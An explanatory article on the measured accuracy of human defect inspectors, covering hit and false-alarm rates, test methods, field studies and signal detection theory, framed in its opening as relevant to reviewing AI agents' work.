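# How accurate human inspectors are at finding defects, and what this implies for reviewing the work of AI agents

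## What does an inspector do, and how is accuracy measured?

Inspectors examine goods to find the ones that fall short of a standard, so that faulty items do not go on to the next stage of assembly or to the customer. Researchers have studied inspectors since the early twentieth century. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the most consistent finding of this research is that inspectors make mistakes. They let some faulty items through and reject some good ones. People who check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code, files or the web, now face the same problem. Factories are a good place to start because a manufacturer can often find out afterwards whether an item was faulty.

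Inspectors check almost everything factories make, and their work varies widely. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) describes inspectors who roll needles under their palms on a flat table to feel whether they are straight, and testers who listen to vacuum cleaners for mechanical faults. Others examine long continuous strips of cloth, glass or cine film. Embrey considers reading medical X-rays almost a classic case of the same task. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had airline inspectors examine a retired Boeing 737. Its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) defines visual inspection to include feeling, smelling, shaking and twisting the parts as well as looking at them.

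### The job, step by step

In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), inspectors from US nuclear weapons sites examined foil tabs from components in which a fault could affect safety. They checked each tab for tears, punctures, creases and places where the foil had folded over on itself, then decided whether the tab was defective. Whether a fold was acceptable depended on its size. Inspectors took about a minute per tab on average.

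Embrey divides inspection into four phases. The inspector takes in evidence from the item, decides whether it is defective, works out which kind of defect it has, and acts. The FAA report cites a slightly different division by the researcher Megaw, in which the inspector searches the item, notices a departure from its ideal state, judges whether the departure counts as a fault under the standard, and accepts the item or rejects it. Both schemes separate finding a possible defect from judging it. See and colleagues consider searching and deciding the two most complex steps in inspection.

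Whether a scratch or other mark counts as a defect can depend on where it is. Quality Magazine describes a scheme that sorts surfaces into class A, which the customer will see, class B, which the customer may see, and class C, which the customer cannot see. Each class has its own list of permitted flaws.

Modern Casting's *Modeling the Inspection Task* advises inspectors to examine the entire part before deciding what to do with it, because otherwise they may send a part for repair and someone may later find a fatal flaw. After deciding, the inspector either returns the part to production or sets it apart, labels it and records what was wrong. Embrey points out that a factory may rework a faulty item or sell it to a less demanding customer instead of scrapping it.

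Inspection by variables means measuring a quantity, such as a diameter or a weight, and comparing it with a limit. Inspection by attributes means looking for discrete blemishes, such as a dent or a crack, and it relies much more on a person's judgement. See and colleagues note that machines are faster and more accurate than people at repetitive measurement, which is where automation has most obviously replaced them. But every measurement carries some error, and Wheeler (2021) points out in *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection* that this error will always cause a factory to reject some good product and ship some bad.

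An inspector may examine every item, which is called full or 100 percent inspection, or only a sample. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) describes the simplest sampling plan. The inspector draws *n* items from a lot and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than a chosen number *c*, the whole lot passes; otherwise, the whole lot fails. Even with a perfect inspector, this plan lets some defective items through because nobody checks the rest of the lot. Under full inspection, defective items get through only when the inspector makes an error. Maisano and colleagues observe that traditional sampling standards assume perfect inspection, and See and colleagues complain that engineers who write inspection procedures often make the same assumption.

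### Four outcomes, and several meanings of "accuracy"

An item is either defective or good, and the inspector either rejects it or accepts it. That gives four possible outcomes. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 items are defective, and the inspector rejects 80 percent of the defective items and 2 percent of the good ones.

| | Defective items (100) | Good items (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector rejects** | 80 hits | 198 false alarms |
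| **Inspector accepts** | 20 misses | 9,702 correct acceptances |

The *hit rate* is the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, here 80 out of 100. A *miss* is a defective item that the inspector accepts, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate, or 20 percent. A *false alarm* is a good item that the inspector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items rejected, here 198 out of 9,900. Writers on quality control use other names for these errors. Maisano and colleagues, for example, call a miss a "false conforming" verdict and a false alarm a "false defective" one.

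An *escape* is a defect that remains in the output after all inspection. With only one inspector, the 20 misses are also 20 escapes. If a second inspector checked the accepted items and caught 15 of those defects, the first inspector would still have 20 misses, but only 5 defects would escape.

Because good items outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, even a false-alarm rate of 2 percent puts 198 good items in the reject bin with the 80 defective ones. Only 29 percent of the 278 rejected items are therefore defective, and the factory pays to scrap or recheck the good ones. Inspection lowers the defect rate from 1 percent among incoming items to about 0.2 percent among accepted ones.

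This inspector gets 9,782 of the 10,000 verdicts right, or 97.8 percent. An inspector who accepted every item without looking would get 99 percent right and catch no defects. The share of correct verdicts mostly reflects the share of items that are good.

Another definition comes from Joseph Juran, an influential writer on quality management. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* gives Juran's formula for an inspector's accuracy as

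(*d* − *k*) / (*d* − *k* + *b*),

where *d* is the number of items the inspector rejected, *k* is the number of good items among them, and *b* is the number of defects that a later check finds the inspector missed. For the example this comes to (278 − 198) / (278 − 198 + 20), or 80 percent. Juran's accuracy is therefore the hit rate under another name. It has the opposite blind spot to the share of correct verdicts, since an inspector who rejected all 10,000 items would score 100 percent. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure needs to say which one it is, and a hit rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

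In the FAA study, one job on the Boeing 737 was to inspect 98 tie-clips, small structural parts in the crown of the fuselage. Technicians had confirmed cracks in 24 of them with an eddy-current instrument, which uses electric currents in the metal to reveal flaws. Eleven inspectors each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips, and reported cracks in between 1 and 12 of the other 74. The inspector with the most hits (21) also had the most false alarms (12), and judged 83 of the 98 clips correctly. Another inspector, with 19 hits and one false alarm, judged 92 correctly. We need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to tell whether the first inspector was better at seeing cracks or just more willing to report them.

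The number of clips rejected ranged from 13 to 33, although the aircraft was the same each time. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* had described this problem in 1972, arguing that whether a product is accepted or rejected too often depends more on the inspection than on the production.

Inspection errors also upset sampling. If *p* is the true defect rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of items that the inspector will call defective is

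*p′* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

In the example, *p* is 1 percent but *p′* is 2.78 percent, nearly three times as high. Suppose the factory samples 100 items from the lot and passes it if the inspector reports no more than two defects. The lot would pass about 92 percent of the time with a perfect inspector, but the same lot would pass only about 47 percent of the time with the inspector from the example.

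### Who knows which items were really defective?

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing whether each item is defective. On a working production line nobody knows this, which is why the factory needs an inspector. To measure accuracy, the factory can plant items whose condition it already knows, have a more senior inspector check the inspector's decisions, or wait to see which defects turn up later.

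*Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* (Purswell and Hoag, 1974) describes a procedure for planting test parts, based on earlier work by Hoag. The evaluators collect good parts and typical defective parts from the line and verify the condition of each. They mark the parts so that they can recognise them and the inspector cannot. They feed the test parts into normal production in random order, at roughly one for every two or three production parts. Two people insert the test parts, and another two retrieve them after inspection and check the inspector's verdicts.

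The evaluators run two tests at the same time, one on the good parts and one on the defective parts. Purswell and Hoag's worked example uses these settings:

| | Good parts | Defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of correct verdicts | 80% | 90% |
| Share that counts as substandard | 70% | 80% |
| Risk of failing an inspector who meets the target | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of passing a substandard inspector | 20% | 5% |
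| Expected number of test parts | 41 | 55 |
| Added to the total for a correct verdict | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Added to the total for a wrong verdict | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Inspector passes if the total falls below | −0.65 | −1.25 |
| Inspector fails if the total rises above | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The scores are based on two hypothetical inspectors, a substandard one who misses 20 percent of defective parts and one who meets the target and misses 10 percent. A miss is twice as likely to come from the substandard inspector, so it adds 0.30, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to the running total. A correct rejection is only slightly more likely to come from the inspector who meets the target, so it subtracts 0.05. Four misses in a row are enough to fail the inspector, while passing takes about 25 correct rejections in a row. Testing part by part needs, on average, about half as many parts as a test with a fixed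 sample size. If the total is still between the limits when the evaluators reach that fixed size, they stop and count the correct verdicts.

The tests on defective parts and on good parts should be run together. An inspector who guessed that a test contained only defective parts could get an excellent score by rejecting anything with the slightest imperfection, and accepting everything would work just as well in a test with only good parts. Purswell and Hoag note that running the two tests at different times leaves the same problem. To do well on both together, the inspector has to be able to tell good parts from defective ones.

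Besides needing the four extra people, the method makes defects far more common than usual. In the example, 55 of the 96 test parts are defective, so on a line where 1 percent of ordinary production is faulty, mixing them in would raise the defect rate to 15 to 20 percent. The score then measures the inspector's performance under unusual conditions, which matters if people search differently for things they rarely see. The test set also contains only defects that somebody has already found and verified, so it leaves out any kind of defect that the whole factory overlooks.

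Evaluators can also test inspectors off the production line, as See did with a set of 100 foil tabs. This gives evaluators much more control, and it let See ask inspectors how confident they were in each verdict. But the conditions differed from an ordinary shift, because the inspectors had first trained until they reached 90 percent accuracy, and they thought aloud as they worked. Purswell and Hoag report Hoag's view that evaluation on the production floor is better than laboratory testing.

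Some factories have used senior inspectors to evaluate the others. This requires no planted parts and keeps the normal defect rate, but senior inspectors make mistakes too. In the earlier example, the inspector found 80 defects and missed 20. If a senior inspector catches 80 percent of the missed defects, or 16, Juran's formula gives 80 / (80 + 16), or 83 percent, for an inspector whose true hit rate is 80 percent. The overestimate is larger if both inspectors tend to miss the same defects. If the senior inspector finds only 10 of the 20, the score rises to 89 percent. A senior inspector who reviews only the rejected items will find false alarms but no misses.

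Waiting for defects to surface further down the line is even cheaper. Purswell and Hoag describe this "downstream" checking as informal, with no procedure to establish how precise the result is. It counts only the misses that somebody later notices and traces back to the inspector. It also gives no false-alarm rate unless someone checks the rejects, because good items that were wrongly rejected never reach the next stage.

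Careful studies run into the same difficulty. Besides the tie-clips, the FAA report lists 64 flaws on the aircraft, 49 of which were included because at least one of the 12 inspectors found them. Thirteen of the 49 were each found by only one inspector. With so many flaws found by just one person, there were very probably others that all 12 missed, and those misses aren't counted. Detection rates calculated from such a list will be too high.

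Latent-class models, which Maisano and colleagues mention, offer a partial solution when nobody knows the true state of the items. These models treat each item's condition as a hidden variable and estimate it, together with each inspector's error rates, from the pattern of verdicts. The estimates depend on assumptions about how the inspectors' errors relate to one another. If a type of crack looks like sound metal to every inspector, their verdicts on it will match those on a good part, and collecting more such verdicts will not reveal the crack.

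## Do inspectors really catch about 80 percent of defects?

A common rule of thumb is that inspectors catch about 80 percent of defects. Trained inspectors have come close to that in careful tests, but measured rates range from 4 to 100 percent, depending on the product and the kind of defect. The 80 percent figure is a reasonable first guess for one trained person looking for several kinds of fairly visible defect, but a bad one for cracks in a bridge.

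### Where the figure comes from

Early in the twentieth century, people in industry considered visual inspection one of the most reliable ways to check qualities they could not measure. That confidence ended between the 1950s and the 1970s, according to Kujawińska and Vogt (2015) in *Human Factors in Visual Quality Control*. Embrey cites a 1973 estimate that 90 percent of all inspection in the United Kingdom still relied on unaided human operators.

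Joseph Juran had raised the problem much earlier, in a two-page 1935 article, "Inspectors' Errors in Quality Control". In 1952 H. J. Jacobson published "A Study of Inspector Accuracy", about inspectors looking for soldering defects. Kujawińska and Vogt list Jacobson's result as 45 to 100 percent, so 80 percent is only one point in that range. They don't explain whether the range is across inspectors or across types of defect.

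By the early 1970s, laboratory experiments pointed to a miss rate of a quarter or more. *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) summarises several of them. In one, well-practised people searched lists of letters as fast as they could for more than one target letter, and missed about 25 percent of the targets. In experiments with simulated circuit boards, discs, lines and geometric shapes, people missed at least 25 percent when they looked for several things at once or worked quickly. The paper also cites Harris and Chaney's 1969 book *Human Factors in Quality Assurance*, which often appears in this literature, but for the economic importance of inspection and not for a detection rate.

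The range closest to the rule of thumb is an error rate of 20 to 30 percent. See and colleagues credit it to Drury and Fox (1975), a collection of papers on human reliability in quality control. Kujawińska and Vogt give the same range but credit it to Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, who wrote a 1986 paper on using two inspectors. The range also appears in See's 2014 slides summarising Sandia National Laboratories' literature review, *Visual inspection* (2012). *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) compared new results with an "industry average of 80%".

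If inspectors miss 20 to 30 percent of defects, they catch 70 to 80 percent. Eighty percent is the top of that range, so citing it as the average makes inspectors look slightly better than they do in the underlying literature.

Kujawińska and Vogt describe the 20 to 30 percent of errors as incorrect classifications, which could also include good items that inspectors rejected. If they do, the figure is a poor measure of how many defects inspectors missed, because most items in an ordinary batch are good.

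Writers disagree even more about the best that inspectors can do. They usually cite Swain and Guttmann, who compiled human error rates for nuclear power plants in 1983. See and colleagues cite them for a minimum error rate of about 0.1 percent, which applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject checks. Kujawińska and Vogt cite them for an error rate of 3 to 10 percent in simple tasks, which is 30 to 100 times as high.

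Even one error in 1,000 is too many for some production lines. In some systems, only one item in a million is defective, according to See and colleagues. If an inspector on such a line rejected one good item in 1,000, the reject bin would hold about 1,000 good items for every defective one. Engineers there look for signs that the process has drifted, such as a shift in an average measurement, because they can detect the shift before they find any defects.

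### Two tests that counted both kinds of error

Schoonard and colleagues worked at IBM, where inspectors examined computer chips under microscopes and removed those that worked electrically but had visible flaws. The chips were often less than a tenth of an inch across. Nine women with at least six months' experience each judged 792 chips over four half-days, at their normal speed of a few seconds per chip. The experimenters had chosen the chips so that 18 percent had flaws. They classified the chips again after the experiment, and this matched their first classification for 98.2 percent of the chips.

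The inspectors missed 23 percent of the flawed chips and rejected 2 percent of the good ones. Overall, about 6 percent of their verdicts were wrong. The inspectors were fairly similar to one another, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points in the miss rate. The kinds of flaw differed much more:

| Flaw | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Too little clearance at the edge of the chip | 6% |
| Mechanical damage | 19% |
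| Solder drops too small, missing or in the wrong place | 24% |
| Flaws in the coating | 40% |
| Neighbouring features touching, or a feature too narrow | 56% |

These inspectors caught 77 percent of defects overall, close to the 80 percent rule of thumb. But they caught fewer than half of the hardest defects in the table and 94 percent of the easiest.

The second test took place at US nuclear weapons sites, where nobody had yet measured the reliability of visual inspection. See recruited 82 inspectors, who each examined 140 of the foil tabs mentioned earlier for eight kinds of defect, including tears, creases, fingerprints, ragged edges and misplaced foil. They rejected 85 percent of the defective tabs and 35 percent of the good ones.

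See concluded that the hit rate was not vastly better than the industry average, and that the inspectors had achieved it with a much higher scrap rate than usual. Most inspectors err in the other direction; See and colleagues report that misses tend to be much more frequent than false alarms.

The weapons inspectors had a higher hit rate than the IBM inspectors, 85 percent to 77, but they also rejected a much larger share of the good items. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defective ones, inspectors with the IBM rates would reject 77 defective items and 198 good ones. Inspectors with the weapons rates would reject 85 defective items and 3,465 good ones. Catching eight more defects would therefore mean rejecting 3,267 more good items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed defect can do, and in a nuclear weapon it may well be. Reporting only that both groups "catch about 80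 percent" would leave out the main difference between them, which is how many good items they reject.

See also tested a way to use a second inspector without inspecting the whole batch again. Inspectors rated their confidence in each verdict. Each inspector first examined 100 tabs, then another 40 that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. If people know when they are likely to be wrong, rechecking only the doubtful items should correct many of the errors. In 2014, before all the data were in, See thought this might improve accuracy, but after seeing the final results, See judged the approach neither effective nor efficient.

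Such a scheme can fail in at least two ways. An inspector who misses a tear has no reason to doubt the verdict, so the tab passes with high confidence and nobody looks at it again. The second inspector also gets the hardest tabs, and may replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Inspecting every tab twice avoids the first problem but has its own difficulties.

The inspectors also rated their workload and stress. See found that their workload was high, mostly because of mental demand and effort. In the earlier slides, See described the test's workload as moderate and noted that inspectors found their daily inspection work more demanding. This is one reason to doubt that they would do better on an ordinary shift than in the experiment.

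### Results from the field

Inspectors of large structures have done much worse than either group. The US Federal Highway Administration tested 49 state inspectors on a set of bridges. *Visual Inspection Results Finalized, Published* (2001), a newsletter article from NDEVC, the agency's centre for validating inspection methods, describes the results for in-depth inspections, which bridge owners order to look closely for particular faults. In one task, the rate of correct calls was 4 percent for signs of cracking and 24 percent for defective bolts. In another, only 7 percent of the inspectors correctly identified a crack. NDEVC concluded that in-depth inspections may miss many of the faults they are meant to find.

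The 7 percent is the share of inspectors who found one particular crack, which may have been unusually hard to find, so it doesn't show that a typical bridge inspector finds 7 percent of all cracks. Still, an owner told after that inspection that there was no crack would have learned very little about whether there was one.

Kujawińska and Vogt list a much higher figure, 52 percent, for routine inspection of highway bridges, from a 2002 paper by Graybeal and colleagues. Routine inspectors mainly grade a bridge's condition on a scale, and two of them can differ by a grade even if neither missed a defect, so it is hard to compare 52 percent with the hit rate of someone who accepts or rejects chips.

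*Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* covers 30 hands-on inspections of bridge specimens with known fatigue cracks. Detection rates varied with field temperature, inspection length, and the inspector's experience and training, so the results of one bridge study may not match those of another.

Better equipment does not necessarily solve the problem, because a person still has to notice and interpret what it reveals. In liquid penetrant testing, a technician spreads a dye that seeps into surface cracks, then looks for the marks it leaves. The Pantex nuclear weapons plant uses the method on weapon components, tools for machining explosives and the hooks of hoists. See and colleagues describe it as one of the most sensitive ways to find surface flaws, but they also cite work from 2000 that put detection at around 50 percent.

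The circuit-board factory that Kujawińska and Vogt studied shows how much rates can vary within a single plant. Over 32 weeks they counted 4,165 defects on boards for the car industry. Workers inspected every board at four times magnification, and at ten times when they were unsure. The boards went through five inspections:

1. The operator who assembled and soldered the components checked the work.
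2. A separate inspector checked the board at another location.
3. The operator who applied the protective coating checked for coating defects.
4. Workers looked for defects again during the functional test.
5. A separate inspector made the final check.

The first two inspections together caught 81 percent of assembly defects and 80 percent of soldering defects, but only 31 percent of impurities. The operator applying the coating caught 11 percent of the coating defects, which Kujawińska and Vogt attribute to combining inspection with production work. They also point out that assembly and soldering defects occur in places inspectors know to check, while impurities and coating defects can be anywhere on the board.

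These percentages are probably too high because, as in the FAA's aircraft study, the total includes only defects that somebody found. Kujawińska and Vogt report that the final inspection caught every defect that reached it, but there was no later check to reveal any it missed. They don't give a false-alarm rate.

Purswell and Hoag quote some of the lowest factory figures. Hoag, Cochran and Oates reported in 1971 that inspectors' "detection proficiency" was between 27 and 38 percent, and a 1965 book by Murrell describes another study with a range of 32 to 65 percent. But Purswell and Hoag also cite the 1971 work for inspection errors of only 5.3 to 12 percent, on metal parts on a production floor, and don't reconcile the two results. Both could be right if proficiency is the share of defects caught and the error rate is the share of all verdicts that are wrong. If 10 percent of parts are defective,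 an inspector who catches 30 percent of the defective ones and never rejects a good part gets only 7 percent of verdicts wrong.

The table below collects the rates. A dash means that the source in the last column gives no false-alarm rate.

| Task and original study | Defects caught | Good items rejected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple checks (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) | up to about 99.9% | — | See and colleagues |
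| Soldering (Jacobson, 1952) | 45–100% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Aircraft landing gear (Heida, 1989) | 57–98% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Nuclear weapons parts | 85% | 35% | See |
| Computer chips | 77% | 2% | Schoonard and colleagues |
| Aircraft (Drury and colleagues, 1997) | 68% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Undersea structures and pipelines (Leach and Morris, 1998) | 53% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
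| Highway bridges, routine (Graybeal and colleagues, 2002) | 52% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Liquid penetrant testing (Stephens, 2000) | about 50% | — | See and colleagues |
| Factory inspection in Murrell (1965) | 32–65% | — | Purswell and Hoag |
| Metal parts (Hoag, Cochran and Oates, 1971) | 27–38% | — | Purswell and Hoag |
| Circuit boards: assembly and soldering | 80–81% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
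| Circuit boards: impurities | 31% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Circuit boards: coating | 11% | — | Kujawińska and Vogt |
| Highway bridges, in-depth: bolts | 24% | — | NDEVC |
| Highway bridges, in-depth: cracks, one task | 4% | — | NDEVC |

Averaging this column would be a mistake because some rows describe one kind of defect and others a mixture, and the ranges may reflect differences between inspectors, defects or occasions. Only two rows include a false-alarm rate. Nothing in the table is more recent than 2015, and most of it is much older, so the table can't show whether today's screens, cameras and lighting have changed the rates.

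### What a typical value can mean

An overall hit rate is a weighted average. If a share *w* of the defects belongs to each kind, and inspectors catch a share *h* of that kind, then the overall rate is

*H* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … ,

with the shares *w* adding up to one. The circuit-board factory shows how much the mixture matters. Its first two inspections caught about 80 percent of soldering and assembly defects and 31 percent of impurities. If impurities made up a tenth of the defects, the overall rate would be 75 percent. If they made up half, it would be about 56 percent. The factory could raise its hit rate considerably by buying cleaner components, even if the inspectors saw no better than before.

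The 77 percent partly reflects the mixture of flaws that Schoonard and colleagues chose. They made sure that their chips included every kind of flaw, with examples from obvious to subtle. More edge-clearance flaws would have raised the number, and more touching features would have lowered it. The weapons inspectors' results also depended on the mixture. In See's preliminary data, accuracy ranged from about 10 percent to about 90 percent across types of defect.

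Borderline items have a large effect on the measured catch rate. Before looking at the results, Schoonard and colleagues had marked 27 of their 990 chips as doubtful. Leaving out those chips, fewer than 3 percent of the total, raised the share of flawed chips caught from 76.8 to 83.5 percent and reduced the false-alarm rate from 2.2 to 1.8 percent. The higher catch rate is more useful if the borderline chips would have worked well enough in a computer. If they would have failed early, leaving them out hides some of the misses that matter most.

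Inspectors sometimes apply the wrong standard. In an informal demonstration, Schoonard and colleagues gave nine people photographs of 38 chips with solder drops close to the limit for missing volume. The participants accepted 86 percent of the chips they should have rejected, a hit rate of 14 percent. They had judged the drops by diameter, but a drop that keeps its shape and is 10 percent narrower has lost 27 percent of its solder. The photographs may have made the task harder than usual, but the result shows that people can miss most defects when a written standard uses a quantity they don't judge well by eye.

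To plan its inspections, a factory therefore needs separate error rates for the kinds of defect it cares about. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* criticises the usual practice of treating an inspector's error rates as constants when designing a sampling plan. Both misses and false alarms vary systematically with the quality of the incoming items, their complexity, the type of fault, the standard and the inspector. The paper proposes including a model of the inspector in the calculation.

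Researchers may also tend to study inspection where it is already going wrong, because a company with no complaints about its inspectors has less reason to pay for a study or publish one. Keller's *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (1989) investigated failures in military missile systems and commercial communication products, after an earlier finding that visual inspection of solder joints was neither effective nor efficient. In *The Illusion Of Quality*, Scazzero and Longenecker tested inspectors at an electronics company and found that they accepted a high proportion of electrical connections they should have rejected. The study also found deficiencies in management. Purswell and Hoag's low figures come from a passage about the poor performance that factories often discover when they measure their inspectors.

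This could make the published record too pessimistic about ordinary factories. But it doesn't explain the bridge results, because the Federal Highway Administration recruited inspectors from 25 state agencies, which can't all have been unusually bad. It also doesn't explain why good inspectors at IBM missed more than half of some kinds of flaw.

Test conditions can raise or lower inspectors' measured accuracy. In their first experiment, Schoonard and colleagues had inspectors judge colour slides of chips, and the five whose accuracy they could analyse got between 10 and 16 percent of verdicts wrong. The error rate was about 6 percent when inspectors viewed real chips under a microscope. The researchers attributed the difference to the slides, which lost fine detail and subtle cues of colour and depth. Studies that use pictures instead of the product can therefore underestimate inspectors'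 accuracy.

Other test conditions also help inspectors. See's participants had just been trained, and they knew that someone would check their verdicts. At IBM, almost one chip in five had a flaw, so the inspectors often saw examples of what they were looking for. Neither group had to meet a production target during the test. Schoonard and colleagues had watched inspectors in several factories and thought that pressure to meet quotas could eventually affect inspectors' decisions. They suspected that errors were less common in their experiment than in practice.

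For an inspector working alone on an ordinary shift, 80 percent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the defects are easy to see and the inspector knows where to look. However, Schoonard and colleagues point out that chips are inspected at several stages of assembly, so a flaw that one inspector misses may still be caught before it reaches the customer.

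## Is a miss poor detection or reluctance to reject?

An inspector may pass a defective item because it looks like a good one, or because the inspector notices something slightly wrong but decides it isn't bad enough to reject. Better lighting could reveal hidden defects, but it would do little for an inspector who already sees the marks and accepts them.

Signal detection theory uses an inspector's hit rate and false-alarm rate to measure separately how well the inspector can tell defective items from good ones and how willing the inspector is to reject. Embrey credits its modern form to groups at Michigan and Harvard that studied how to detect signals in noisy channels, such as radar. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection among the theory's later uses, along with lie detection, jury verdicts and medical diagnosis.

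### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose that each item gives the inspector some amount of evidence, on a single scale, that it is defective. Defective items tend to give more evidence than good ones, but both kinds vary. A shadow on a good foil tab can look like a tear, and a real tear can be hard to see. Noise in the inspector's nervous system can also make the same tab look different on two occasions. A graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs therefore has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for good items and one for defective items.

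The inspector chooses a cut-off on this scale and rejects every item above it. The hit rate is the share of the defective curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the good curve above it. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off sorts every item correctly.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the cut-off. In the simplest version of the theory both curves are normal distributions of equal width, and then

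d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that percentage of a normal distribution lies, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the inspector can't tell defective items from good ones at all. A positive *c* means that the inspector leans towards accepting items, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards rejecting them.

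In See's study, weapons inspectors rejected 85 percent of defective tabs and 35 percent of good ones. Here *z*(85%) is 1.04 and *z*(35%) is −0.39, so d′ is about 1.42 and *c* is about −0.33. For a hypothetical inspector who rejects 80 percent of defective tabs and 5 percent of good ones, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and *c* is about +0.40. The hypothetical inspector catches fewer defects but is much better at telling defective tabs from good ones.

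If an inspector's cut-off moves while d′ stays the same, the hit rate and false-alarm rate rise or fall together. Plotting one against the other traces a curve, which engineers named the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. These are some points on the curves for the two cases:

| Good items rejected | Defects caught if d′ = 1.42 | Defects caught if d′ = 2.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 56% |
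| 5% | 41% | 80% |
| 20% | 72% | 95% |
| 35% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% |

If the weapons inspectors had rejected only 5 percent of good tabs, they would have caught about 41 percent of the defective ones. Their actual hit rate was high largely because they rejected tabs readily.

By the same calculation, the tie-clip inspector from the earlier comparison who had 21 hits and 12 false alarms had a d′ of about 2.1 and a *c* close to zero. The one with 19 hits and one false alarm had a d′ of about 3.0 and a *c* of about 0.7. So the inspector who found more cracks seems to have been more willing to report them, but no better at seeing them.

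Those figures are uncertain because they rest on so few clips. One more false alarm would have lowered the second inspector's d′ to about 2.7, and with no false alarms the formula would have given infinity. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, describes a conventional fix for this, replacing a rate of zero with 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of items.

Values of d′ calculated from pooled rates, like the 1.42 for the weapons inspectors, are only approximate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of someone in a memory test who recognises 98 percent of the faces shown earlier but also claims to recognise 50 percent of new ones. That person has a d′ of 2.0 and a very lenient cut-off. Someone with a very strict cut-off, who recognises 50 percent of the earlier faces and claims to recognise 2 percent of new ones, would also have a d′ of 2.0. But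 averaging the two people's rates gives 74 and 26 percent, and a d′ of only 1.28. The 82 weapons inspectors very probably used different cut-offs too, and if they did, 1.42 understates how well a typical inspector could tell the tabs apart.

### Where should the cut-off be?

The best cut-off depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of error costs. To calculate it, we compare the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. Their ratio, β, is how many times more likely that amount of evidence is to come from a defective item than from a good one. Where curves of equal width cross, β is 1. The value that gives the best results in the long run is

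β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V*ₐ + *C*ₓ) / (*V*ₕ + *C*ₘ)],

where

- *p* is the defect rate;
- *V*ₐ is the value of accepting a good item;
- *C*ₓ is the cost of a false alarm;
- *V*ₕ is the value of rejecting a defective item;
- *C*ₘ is the cost of a miss.

All the costs are positive numbers. The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of good items for each defective one. When it is large, a lenient cut-off produces many false alarms, so the inspector should require more evidence before rejecting an item. The sum *V*ₐ + *C*ₓ is what the factory loses by rejecting a good item instead of accepting it. The sum *V*ₕ + *C*ₘ is what it loses by accepting a defective item instead of rejecting it, and the larger this sum is, the less evidence the inspector should need.

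When the curves have equal width, the best *c* is the natural logarithm of β*, divided by d′. The table applies this to the imaginary inspector with a d′ of 2.49, on a line where 1 percent of items are defective. For simplicity, it counts only the costs of errors.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | β* | Best *c* | Defects caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 99 | +1.85 | 27% | 0.1% |
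| 20 times | 4.95 | +0.64 | 73% | 3% |
| 99 times | 1 | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 0.099 | −0.93 | 99% | 38% |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, this inspector does best by letting almost three-quarters of the defects through. A low hit rate is therefore not always a sign of bad inspection, and neither is a large number of rejects. On a line with 1 percent defective tabs, the weapons inspectors' cut-off would be the best one for them if a miss were about 160 times as bad as a false alarm.

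People don't follow the formula exactly. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, Chi and Drury (1998) had ten people inspect the numbers printed on computer-generated images of chips, under different defect rates and payoffs. Of the five models they tested, the best-fitting one had people maximising their expected payoff, with an adjustment for "sluggish beta", the tendency to move the cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* proposes giving each inspector a score between 0 and 1 for "lability", or responsiveness to costs, rewards and probabilities. An inspector with a score of 0 has the same error rates whatever the circumstances.

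A factory rarely knows its costs well enough to calculate β* precisely, but precision is not essential because, as Embrey points out, a wide range of cut-offs around the best one gives nearly the same overall value.

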